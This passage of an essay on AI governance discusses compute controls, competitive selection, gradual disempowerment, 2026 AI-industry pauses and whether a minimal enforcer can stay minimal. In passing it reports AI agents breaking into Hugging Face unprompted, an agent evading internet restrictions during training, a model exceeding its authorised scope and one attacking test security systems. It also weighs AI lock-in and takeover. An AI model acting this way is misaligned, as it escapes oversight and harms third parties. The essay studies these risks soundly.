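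These controls can also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A town that wants to check its water system with the best available AI may have to wait for a company in another country to approve its request. Controls at a few developers spare communities from surveillance, but they make every community's defence depend on those developers.

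The controls last only until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify and which its developer can't withdraw. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that the best open-weight models it tested trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. The study measured the gap only in hacking ability, not in biology.

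If open-weight models needed four to seven months to match Astra, they would match it between January and April 2027. They may well take longer. AISI does not claim that they will keep pace with the large jumps of spring 2026, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, performed significantly below the newest frontier models. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 set a new high for open-weight models and that its safeguards did not block attempts at misuse. Defenders therefore have some months to repair their systems if the developer of a closed model gives them early access.

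Buterin describes a stronger control for an emergency. Large AI chips would keep running only if several international bodies approved them every week. These bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two by withholding approval. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so no government could exempt its own army. He regards both this control and liability as temporary, because something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

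### Where one weak member endangers everyone

Suppose again that fifty communities each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, but that each failure harms only the community where it happens. About one community would fail every two years, and the other forty-nine could send help and learn from the failure. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one in a given year would still be 39.5 per cent, but there would be almost no chance of all fifty failing at once. Having many communities is then an advantage. How much can safely be left to each community therefore depends on how far the damage spreads.

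| Danger | Who suffers if one community is careless | What each community can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on a local hospital or water supply | Mostly that community | Secure its systems and keep backups |
| A flaw in widely used software | Anyone who has not installed the repair | Install repairs quickly, once somebody has found the flaw |
| A contagious engineered disease | Possibly everyone | Filter air, test and vaccinate, which may be enough if the disease does not spread too fast |
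| Publication of a dangerous AI model | Everyone, because nobody can recall the copies | Use the months before publication to prepare |
| A cheap weapon with no defence | Everyone within its reach | Very little |

In the first two cases, communities can set their own standards and mainly need to share information about flaws and repairs. A careless community is still a nuisance, since attackers can use its computers to reach others. Buterin's proposed liability for hijacked equipment addresses this while leaving the community free to run its own affairs.

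Disease is an intermediate case. Good air filters protect a community even when its neighbours have none, but they may not be enough if a neighbour lets people make dangerous viruses without supervision. Communities could have different policies on masks and vaccination while all supervising the few laboratories and suppliers needed to make such viruses.

The last two dangers leave no safe way for a community to opt out. If forty-nine communities forbid publishing a model that can help people make such a weapon and one allows it, people in all fifty can download the model. These dangers require a common rule and a way to enforce it on a community that refuses. A short list of forbidden acts would interfere with pluralism much less than a general duty to prevent catastrophe, which could justify watching everyone and would be hard to limit.

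The cyber and biology evidence from 2026 favors a short list over Bostrom's panopticon. Dangerous hacking capabilities still appear first at a few developers, and novices mostly failed in the one large laboratory trial. That conclusion would change if the necessary materials and skills became as common as glass and batteries. Bostrom points out that people might then have only hours or days to respond, while international agreements can take decades. Communities would therefore have to agree on a common rule, and on how to enforce it, before they knew which technology would make it necessary.

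## Does competition under permissive rules wear away human values?

A short list of forbidden acts might stop one community from destroying the others. But communities that obey the list still compete for energy, customers and members, and those that grow fastest end up with more of all three. This gradual process is called competitive selection. It threatens human values if communities grow fastest without leisure, honesty, or care for people who cannot earn a living.

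### Three worries about competition

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated three worries that people often treat as one. The most familiar is that human labour will become uncompetitive. Carlsmith expects that AI will eventually do almost every job more efficiently than any person could, but he points out that human values could still compete. When a parent hires a guard to protect her children, the guard's work serves her values. AI systems could likewise do all the work for purposes that people chose, provided that people kept enough property or income to direct them.

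A different worry is that competition leaves all the competitors worse off. Suppose two countries each have an income of 100 and spend 30 on weapons because neither dares to spend less than the other. If both cut their spending to 5, the balance of power would stay the same and each would have 25 more for other things. Settlers racing to claim star systems could likewise burn most of what they found in order to travel faster, even though all of them would rather go slowly. Coordination can solve such problems because every party gains from an agreement, but each has to check that the others comply and believe that the agreement will last. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to help with both by making contracts easier to monitor and credible commitments easier to make.

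The hardest worry to answer is that good values are themselves a handicap. If one of the two countries valued weapons for their own sake, a cut from 30 to 5 would take away 25 units of what it most wants, so the treaty would offer it nothing. It might agree to avoid a war that would destroy its arsenal, but it would have no reason to slow down. The other country could pay it to disarm, but the weapons-loving country would demand more than it thought its arsenal was worth, and would spend the money on growing in some other way. Carlsmith compares agents of this kind to locusts, because they want only to grow and consume as fast as possible.

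| Worry | Who would gain from stopping it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour cannot compete | People who live by their work | Property or income that does not depend on work |
| Competition leaves everyone worse off | All the competitors | An agreement that they can check and trust |
| Good values are a handicap | Everyone except the competitor with the advantage | Keeping such competitors from arising or becoming powerful |

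### Can good people copy whatever works?

The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that agents with good values can copy any competitive strategy and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, adapted the idea to AI from a mathematical argument about games such as noughts and crosses. The second player in these games can't have a guaranteed way to win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, since an extra move never hurts.

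The assumption is plausible for rivals who want resources to use later. Suppose one AI wants to fill the universe with happy beings and another wants to fill it with paper clips. Both need energy, computers and protection from attack, and can gather these in the same way. They differ only in what they finally make. If the AI with good values starts with 99 per cent of the resources, it should end up with about 99 per cent.

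Carlsmith lists several ways the assumption could fail. Someone who refuses to lie or steal cannot copy a rival who does both. A group that cares about humans has to supply them with food and air and keep them safe, while a rival made up entirely of software doesn't have to do this and can threaten the humans. The most competitive strategy might involve something that good people want to prevent, such as creating workers who suffer. Careful people may lose to reckless ones, because a year spent deciding whether to settle another star system gives everyone else a year's lead. And some values may be easier to spread by persuasion.

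Human error creates a further difficulty, because an AI that respects its owner's bad decisions will do worse than one that pursues its own goals with all its skill. The first AI could overrule its owner for the owner's benefit, but then the owner would no longer be in control.

Ground rules deal with only part of this list. If an enforcer reliably punishes theft and fraud, honest people lose little by being honest. But a group can hurry, value growth for its own sake, or decline to support dependants without breaking any rule against force or fraud. A Nozick-style framework would have to allow this.

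However, the strategy-stealing assumption does not have to hold against every possible rival. Carlsmith concedes that he is free to imagine whichever rival would have the advantage. Real competition may never produce an agent that wants only to grow, or may produce one with handicaps. For instance, an agent that nobody trusts would have to offer better terms in every deal.

### The effect of one percentage point

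Suppose two groups can each earn 10 per cent a year on what they own. One reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its income on music, holidays and care for the weak, so it grows at 9 per cent. The group that reinvests everything starts with only 1 per cent of all resources. With continuous growth, its holdings after *t* years, divided by those of the other group, are

(1/99) × *e*^((0.10 − 0.09)*t*).

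The two are equal when *t* = ln 99 ÷ 0.01, which is about 460 years. After another 460 years, the faster-growing group has 99 per cent. If both growth rates were ten times as high, at 100 and 90 per cent, the two would be equal after 46 years.

Hardly anyone would notice for a long time, because after a century at the lower rates the faster group would still hold less than 3 per cent. The slower group never becomes poorer, and by the time the two are equal, it owns nearly a billion billion times what it started with.

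No economy could use that much energy without leaving the solar system. The sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as people now use. If the groups' resources were energy, they would need the sun's entire output after about 340 years, when the faster group would have about 23 per cent of the total. After that they would have to travel to other stars, and because nothing travels faster than light, they could not keep growing exponentially. If both growth rates were ten times higher, they would reach this limit in about 34 years, but the faster group's share would still be 23 per cent. In this example, faster growth gives people less time to react but doesn't change how far selection gets before resources run out.

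The slower group could copy its rival by reinvesting everything and holding its concerts at the end. That works if it cares only about the total amount of music over the whole future, but not if it cares about people alive now, who gain nothing from a concert in 460 years. Strategy-stealing therefore suits patient values much better than values that include kindness to one's contemporaries.

### Would the result be bad?

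In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) described two ways in which competition could remove what people value even as life became more intelligent and complex. Both begin with uploads, which are human minds copied onto computers. In the first, uploads can buy arithmetic, language skills and even personal decisions from specialised programs. Those who buy these services gradually displace those who insist on thinking for themselves. The economy ends up consisting of programs that trade with one another. Perhaps none of them would be conscious, in which case the economy could be enormously rich without benefiting anyone.

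In the second, the winners are conscious but do nothing except work. Friendship, games and art helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that they will help future minds compete. He described both outcomes, without predicting either, to show that a long record of progress is a poor reason to expect evolution to keep producing things worth having.

Bostrom thinks modern life is a misleading guide because human desires have not adapted to modern conditions. People could have many more descendants by donating to sperm and egg banks, but few want to. Humans also reproduce slowly, which has allowed economies to grow faster than populations and average incomes to rise. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. If their number doubled every week, one upload would become more than a thousand in ten weeks, while an economy that doubled every year would grow by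 about 14 per cent in that time. A guaranteed income for every upload would soon be impossible to pay unless something limited copying.

Play and art might survive as a way of showing off. A peacock's tail advertises his health because only a healthy bird can grow one, and people may dance or tell jokes for a similar reason. Bostrom doubts that this would protect much. Uploads can reproduce without attracting mates, and they could hire an auditor to certify their abilities with fewer resources than writing a poem would take. Some displays are also pure waste. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, rival Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

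Robin Hanson made a similar prediction about space in 1998. As Assadi explains the argument in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, settlers who use resources for anything besides spreading will gradually lose ground to settlers who only spread, until beings whose main goal is to reproduce dominate the universe.

Hanson and Bostrom agree about much of the mechanism but differ about how bad the result would be. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson described a society of uploads who work most of the time for wages near subsistence. He thought their lives could still be worth living, because poor people in the past often found theirs to be, and because selection might favour workers who enjoyed their work. Bostrom thought a world of constant drudgery would be radically impoverished even if the workers were conscious, and that a world without consciousness would be a catastrophe.

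Part of this disagreement is factual. An agent that wanted only to grow would still have to design spacecraft and solve new problems, so it would probably be highly intelligent. If every mind that can model itself is conscious, consciousness would survive the competition. Carlsmith treats this as an open question. He is less hopeful about kindness, because cooperation benefits an agent only when others have something to offer. He thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly lead to a future so bad that people should be willing to restrain it.

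Goldstein and Salib reject one of his starting points, that a good future needs powerful agents who care about what is good. They reply that markets serve whatever preferences people have. This is a good reply when the traders are people, but it is much weaker when the traders might be unconscious. A market serves whoever can pay, so two unconscious programs could trade with perfect efficiency without making anyone happier.

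### What could stop the process?

The spread of farming may have changed nearly everyone's life through competition, without anyone choosing the change. Farming produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Assadi calls this a plausible reading of the evidence. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, whether or not it turns out to be good.

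Many practices survive today even though they put people at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more tightly than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. But he argues that selection has had little time to act on modern institutions. Technology changes so quickly that a practice may stop being an advantage long before the people who use it have displaced everyone else. If invention eventually slowed, selection could have enough time to eliminate disadvantageous practices.

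The process would stop once all the available resources were in use, if owners could keep what they had. In the example of the two groups, the faster one would have 23 per cent of the sun's energy when none was left to claim. It could then grow only by using its share more efficiently, buying from the other group or attacking it. If defence had a strong advantage, the slower group could refuse to sell and carry on with its concerts. Distance might provide this advantage, since an attacker would have to send a large force between stars to overcome a small one. But the most efficient structures in space might be huge and unable to dodge, which would make them hard to defend.

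Stable values would also help keep a group's aims from drifting. Even if no group starts out wanting to grow for its own sake, members who care a little more about growth may gain influence in each generation until the group's aims have changed. AI systems could prevent this drift. Assadi notes that they need not age, that they can correct errors in stored information, and that people might be able to reset them to an earlier state if their goals changed. But stability doesn't slow a group that already values only growth, and it preserves mistaken values along with good ones.

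If none of these conditions holds, people would have to restrain competition through a treaty or a world government, but a power strong enough to limit everyone's growth would bring its own dangers.

Assadi suggests a way to put a lower limit on the chance of an evolutionary future. He assumes that such a future is inevitable unless there is a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defence. If each has a 78 per cent chance of appearing given that the others have not, the chance that none appears is 0.22³, or about 1 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the result is 12.5 per cent. The calculation shows how much confidence it takes to dismiss an evolutionary future, but it doesn't establish which probabilities are right, and the assumption of inevitability may be too strong.

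### Losing influence without losing a fight

People could also lose control of the future much sooner, without any agent that values growth for its own sake. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think most of us underestimate how much this dependence matters, because we have never seen a society without it.

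Labour receives about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most of those customers earn their money by working. If AI does the work, customers lose their wages and much of their influence. This can happen without any firm wanting it. A company that has people check every decision will be slower than a competitor that lets AI decide, so even managers who prefer human judgement come under pressure to give it up.

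Governments face similar pressure from rival governments. They now depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated police and weapons could remove that restraint. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, such as some oil exporters, whose governments get most of their income from abroad and can give less attention to their citizens.

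On culture, Kulveit and colleagues argue that beliefs have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write and pass on ideas could keep such a belief going. The paper's small example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 sometimes adopted a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but the case shows that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

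Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever while they control a shrinking share of the economy, like the group that grew at 9 per cent. In the absolute form, they can no longer afford necessities, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. A society might move gradually from the first to the second.

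People would presumably notice and try to use one institution to repair another, but each repair makes them depend more on the institution that carries it out. If the state taxes AI profits and supports everyone, people can still buy what they need, but they then depend on the state at a time when it depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

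Their case rests on historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives, which can show how people might lose influence but not how likely this is. They suggest tracking AI's share of national income and the proportion of companies' major decisions that AI systems make, which would at least show whether the process had begun.

### Could voters keep the economy working for them?

Goldstein and Salib think this picture leaves out how democracies respond to pressure. They expect voters to demand redistribution, which would keep people fed and also preserve their influence as customers. If AI systems produced goods worth 1,000 and the state collected 600 in tax and paid it to citizens, citizens could buy 60 per cent of the output, so companies would still have to make things that people wanted.

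They also argue that a state living on taxes from AI would differ from a rentier state. The economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, applied the term only to states whose main income comes from abroad and takes few citizens to collect. A government that taxes privately owned AI needs the owners' cooperation. If the owners refused to pay or shut their machines down, the government would lose revenue, much as it does when workers strike. Norway has great oil wealth and still has a responsive government, which they attribute to its need for both votes and private companies.

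The comparison with a strike is the weakest part of this reply, because a government can seize a data centre but can't use a nurse's skill without her. Its ability to keep the machines running would depend on how many people that took, and advanced AI would reduce the number. Norway is reassuring for now, but its government still relies on human soldiers, police and engineers.

Goldstein and Salib themselves rely on seizure in another argument. They say that if a single private company owned all the AI labour, a majority of voters could easily take its wealth or regulate it heavily, so it would hardly matter to voters how few people owned AI. But owners who are so easy to expropriate have little power to restrain the government by withholding AI labour. Citizens would then depend almost entirely on elections for protection, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that elections would remain effective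 once the state no longer needed its citizens for anything else. Goldstein and Salib's argument therefore works only as long as democracy lasts, as does their argument from error correction.

Who owns AI would affect how much those institutions had to do. Goldstein and Salib criticise *Gradual Disempowerment* for saying little about this. Politics would be very different depending on whether the government owned one dominant system, a handful of companies competed fiercely, ordinary people owned cheap models that did most valuable work, or billions of AI agents owned themselves. Redistribution could move a country towards broad ownership, because people with money to spare can buy shares in AI. The state would then depend on a large part of the population for its revenue. This would protect people only if they acquired their shares before they lost the power to insist on them.

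The reply also deals mainly with one society at a time. A country that spends a tenth of its income on citizens who no longer work is like the group that grows at 9 per cent. A rival that reinvests everything will outgrow it unless supporting citizens brings some advantage in return, such as better ideas or less unrest. Voters can decide to accept slower growth, but they have no control over what the rival does. How much the difference matters depends on whether a smaller country can defend itself against a larger one, and on how long the difference in growth lasts.

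### What AI companies did in 2026

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI companies interrupted some of their work in 2026, and their conduct gives limited evidence about whether competitors can restrain themselves.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is what one would expect if restraint is a handicap, since a promise to pause puts a company at a greater disadvantage when its rivals have made no such promise.

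By August, however, two leading companies had paused some of their work. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably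 stayed within its authorised scope.

OpenAI's rivals did not wait for it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. So a company can hold back a product while its competitors carry on, at least for a few weeks. But these pauses followed failures in the companies' own systems. An agent that breaks into other people's computers can bring lawsuits and investigations, which gives the company a selfish reason to stop it. No single company has a similar reason to slow down because people are losing jobs or influence across the economy. The pauses are therefore weak evidence against gradual disempowerment.

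In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026) reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment. Admitting evaluators is easier for a company to do alone than slowing down, which could make it lose its competitive position.

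Some of the people whose agreement would matter most are unconvinced. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, September 2026).

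If all the companies would prefer a slower race, they have a coordination problem, and a limit that each could verify might solve it. But if one company wants to be ahead however fast the race goes, the others cannot solve the problem by agreeing among themselves. We cannot tell from public endorsements which of these is true, because a company that is behind gains from a general slowdown and a company that is ahead can praise one without accepting it. It would be more informative if a company accepted a verifiable limit on its own pace while it was ahead.

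## Can the power that enforces minimal rules stay minimal?

A ban on cheap weapons would have to hold in every community, and a limit on competitors that care only about growth may have to bind even the strongest of them. An enforcer able to impose either rule could probably impose much else. People who propose such an enforcer usually promise that it will be minimal, but "minimal" has at least four meanings, and an enforcer can be minimal in one sense and not in the others.

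### Four meanings of "minimal"

An enforcer can be minimal in four ways. It may have few rules to enforce, such as a single ban on making engineered viruses. It may use little force, like a football referee, who can send a player off but cannot lock him up. It may gather little information, like a ticket inspector, who learns only whether each passenger has paid. Or it may have little discretion, like a speed camera that records every car above the limit and no others.

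Enforcing even a few rules can require extensive surveillance, force and discretion. Suppose the world's only law banned bombs small enough to fit in a suitcase. Police would have to search suitcases everywhere, enter countries that refused to let them in, and decide which electronic parts looked suspicious. A chess federation has far more rules but needs almost no force, because a player who rejects them can stop playing.

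Limiting an enforcer's power in one respect can mean expanding it in another. Inspectors who are not allowed to look inside data centres cannot tell a dangerous AI project from weather forecasting, so they might have to close every large data centre. They would gather less information but use more force and impose a much broader rule.

### What the enforcer has to do

The table lists what an enforcer of two example rules would need. The first rule bans building an AI system that can design a weapon able to kill millions, or using such a system to make one. The second requires communities to let their members leave.

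| Task | Information | Force | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a forbidden project | What large computers are running and what new models can do | Entry to sites whose owners refuse | Deciding which research is too dangerous |
| Attributing it | Records that link a model or an attack to whoever is responsible | Seizing equipment as evidence | Deciding how much proof is enough |
| Stopping it in time | Warning before the model spreads or the weapon is ready | Shutting down a defended site within hours or days | Acting on suspicion |
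| Protecting exit | Whether members know of other places and can reach them | Opening a border that a community defends | Telling contentment from manipulation |
| Judging disputes | Evidence that each side wants to keep secret | Making the loser comply | Applying the rules to cases their authors did not foresee |
| Amending the rules | How the technology has changed | Imposing the new rule on people who accepted only the old one | Choosing what to forbid next |

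An AI project is easiest to detect during training, which for the biggest models takes a building full of chips and a power supply that is hard to hide. But the finished model is only a file, and running it takes far fewer machines than training it. To find every copy, an enforcer would have to monitor a great many ordinary computers.

Attacks are harder to attribute when software can act without orders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack it. An enforcer that saw only the break-in could not have distinguished a company's accident from a government's operation, and the two call for different responses.

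An agency that finds a half-built uranium plant may have months to debate its response, but anyone with access to an AI model could copy it to another country before a council had met. Officials enforcing rules on AI would therefore need permission to act early, on weaker evidence. They would also need AI that could match the systems they were policing. If the rule forbids AI above a certain level of ability, the enforcer must either fall behind anyone who cheats or exempt itself, in which case the body that is hardest to stop also has the most dangerous AI system in the world.

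Even a precise rule leaves room for discretion, because somebody has to keep it up to date. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above a fixed amount of computation, and better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability by two-thirds each year. After five years, a run 243 times smaller than the limit would produce the ability that the treaty was meant to prevent. Whoever lowers the limit to keep up with these improvements decides what everyone else may build.

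### From protection agencies to a minimal state

Nozick thought an enforcer could become a state without violating anyone's rights. He was answering anarchists such as the economist Murray Rothbard, who objected that every state taxes people without their consent and suppresses other suppliers of protection.

The argument starts with people who have rights but no government. They hire agencies for protection. Fighting is expensive, so the agencies agree on courts to settle disputes between their clients. An agency with many clients can settle more of their disputes internally, which is cheaper, so it attracts even more clients. Eventually one agency, or a federation of them, dominates the territory.

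A few people still protect themselves or hire small independent agencies. The dominant agency may simply stop those who attack others or take reckless risks, and it must leave alone those whose methods are as reliable as its own. Others fall between these extremes because they might punish the innocent, for example by convicting on thin evidence. Nozick argues that the dominant agency may forbid their methods if it compensates anyone the ban disadvantages. The natural compensation is free or subsidised protection. Once the agency controls how others use force and protects the people it has restricted, it is a minimal state, even though nobody intended to create one.

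This argument relies on an unusually weak view of rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Nozick explains this with a legal distinction. Others need the holder's consent to infringe a right protected by a property rule, but they may infringe one protected only by a liability rule if they pay for the loss. Nozick gives the independents' right to use their own methods only liability-rule protection, although he later insists on consent when he discusses people's property and labour. The entry points out that the weaker view would also let a state tax people without their consent if its protection was worth at least what they paid. Nozick's argument for a minimal state could therefore also justify a larger one.

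His state also needs more information than its few tasks suggest. It has to know which independents use reliable methods, and monitoring them may be the only way to find out.

### How permission to forbid grows with the danger

Nozick was mostly concerned with risks to individuals. He considered a formula under which an act violates someone's rights if its expected harm to that person, the probability *p* times the size of the harm *H*, is at least a fixed value *c*. That makes the threshold probability *c*/*H*. He saw that the formula does not suit theft, since stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. But anyone who forbids risky acts needs some threshold, and a sensible one falls as the possible harm rises.

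An enforcer that protects a whole population would probably add up the harm to everyone. If it forbids any act with a one in a million chance of killing one person, then by the same standard it could forbid an act with a one in a million billion chance of killing a billion people. No biology laboratory or AI developer could prove that its work was safer than that. Nobody can measure such small probabilities either, so the enforcer would decide what to forbid by guessing. Nozick has a reason to reject this sum, since he believes that one person's losses cannot be added to another's. But an enforcer that rejected it would have to treat a risk to one hermit the same as an equally probable risk to all of humanity.

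Having to compensate the people it restricts gives the enforcer a reason to forbid sparingly, but this restraint also weakens as the danger grows. If closing all laboratories of a certain kind would cost $10 billion in compensation, and an accident in one of them could do $100 trillion of damage, closing them is worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above 1 in 10,000. Nozick also noted that nobody can compensate a person for being killed, and that allowing dangerous acts and paying victims afterwards would frighten many people who were never harmed. Both points favour banning dangerous acts in advance, and they apply most strongly to catastrophes.

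### Who holds the state to its limits?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares Nozick's minimal state to a company, with executives, shareholders and clients instead of rulers and voters. But it has no competitors to keep its prices down and its service good, and enough competition to do that would end the monopoly that makes it a state. Nozick proposed no constitutional checks to take the place of competition.

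In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan tried to separate a protective state from a productive one. The protective state acts like an umpire, enforcing rights that people have already agreed on. It only has to establish whether somebody broke a rule, and it would be absurd to vote on whether, say, a man stole a car. The productive state supplies things that people cannot easily buy for themselves, such as flood defences, so its members have to vote on how much they want and who pays.

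Policing AI involves both kinds of decision. An umpire can decide whether a company exceeded a limit on computation, but deciding how low to set the limit means weighing safety against other goals, such as faster medical research. A body that does both jobs can write a new rule whenever the existing ones stop it from doing what it wants. Buchanan's distinction is therefore a good reason to keep the enforcer from amending its own rules, but it leaves open who would stop the enforcer from doing so anyway.

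Anthony de Jasay, a Hungarian-born economist, thought that nobody could keep a state minimal. He compared a constitution to a chastity belt whose wearer keeps the key. A limit on the state holds only if someone enforces it against the state. The state can ignore an enforcer weaker than itself, and an enforcer stronger than the state is the real state, with nothing to limit it. He also argued that whoever wins control of a government has much to gain from loosening the limits on it.

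Some governments obey courts that have no army, which De Jasay's argument implies they would not do. A government that ignores a judgment may find that officials stop cooperating, soldiers hesitate and voters turn against it. None of these people could overpower the state alone, but a constitution helps them act together by giving them a shared standard for when the government has gone too far. This works only while the government needs the cooperation of many people.

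Goldstein and Salib draw on selectorate theory, a model of that need developed by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A leader stays in power by satisfying a winning coalition, the people whose support is enough to keep the leader there. Suppose a country has 100 residents and a budget of 100. The leader can spend the budget on public security, which is worth 3 to every resident, or divide it among the coalition. With a coalition of 51, each supporter's share would be just under 2, so security would please them more. With a coalition of 5, each share would be 20, so the leader would divide the money among them and the other 95 residents would get nothing.

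Goldstein and Salib use the theory to argue that democracies will continue to supply public goods in the far future. Under the same theory, automated enforcement could go wrong because the people whose support matters may be the few who control the AI systems that do the inspecting, judging and policing.

### One superintelligence with a few rules

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described an enforcer that would need no human coalition. In his "Sysop Scenario", one benevolent superintelligence serves as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People can do as they like with their own share, but anyone who tries to turn theirs into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house gets an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that the scenario sounded like a child's fantasy, but he wanted to show that an all-powerful machine need not be meddlesome.

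He reached this scenario by asking what would happen if many communities each had a superintelligence. If attack were stronger than defence, one of the superintelligences would sooner or later conquer everybody else. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If defence were stronger, a ruling class could torture trillions of minds behind defences that no rescuer could break. In either case, a right of exit would be useless to the victims. A single power underneath all the communities would solve both problems, and people could still build very different societies.

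Yudkowsky's Sysop is minimal only in its number of rules. Nobody can resist its force, and it has to know what every home computer is running so that it can stop anyone from creating a mind there to torment. It also has to decide which programs can suffer, a question on which philosophers disagree. The rules themselves include some large political decisions. Yudkowsky suggested giving each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the solar system. Anyone who created a new citizen would have to provide it with a minimum amount of matter, energy or computing power, so that people could not become poor by copying themselves.

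The card comparison also counts against the scenario. If each new superintelligence has a 2 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor among fifty is about 64 per cent. A Sysop replaces fifty draws with one, which lowers the chance to 2 per cent. But if the Sysop is itself an aggressor, no other superintelligence is left to resist it.

In 2001 Yudkowsky was not very worried that an AI enforcing the rules would abuse its power. He thought that humans abuse power because evolution rewarded their ancestors for it, and that a designed mind would have no such tendency. GPT-5.6 Sol has no such evolutionary history, but it still often tried to attack the security systems around it in an OpenAI test where getting past them was an alternative to doing a hard task. Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone.

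He wanted a well-designed AI, not its programmers, to decide whether the scenario was a good idea. The AI would reject it if, for example, no single entity could be trusted with so much power. But this leaves the AI that would hold the power to judge whether any entity should hold it.

### Could one institution hold power for ever?

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain why an enforcer run by AI could last far longer than any government has. Human institutions drift because their members die and successors reinterpret the founders' aims. AI systems could store an exact description of those aims in many places and correct errors in the copies. They could also keep the original AI available for later systems to consult about new cases. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could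 pursue its aims for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

This argument is about what is technically possible, and it applies to a short list of ground rules as well as to a detailed plan. If the founders' definition of a person left out some minds that can suffer, the enforcer might faithfully preserve that mistake.

Goldstein and Salib reply that there is no obvious path from advanced AI in liberal democracies to an institution this dominant. It is unclear why groups that count on regular changes of power would agree to a permanent arrangement. These groups can already bind themselves with contracts, laws and constitutions, which vary in strength and duration, and would have little reason to choose the strongest and longest-lasting kind. AI agents might also have their own goals and come into conflict with the leaders who used them to suppress the population.

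The reply is persuasive about a bargain that people make calmly, knowing its consequences. But an enforcer could become dominant without anyone agreeing to that. After an attack that killed millions, governments might create a body whose only job was to shut down forbidden AI projects. It would need to monitor every data centre, overpower any defender and own the best AI. It would then have much of the power described in *AGI and Lock-in*, even though its founders had voted for only one rule. Disloyal AI agents might weaken a dictator, but they could just as well share the gains with him or take over themselves.

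### The nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already polices a narrow rule across most of the world by checking that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It has no troops and cannot punish anyone. If its board finds that a state has broken its obligations, the board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

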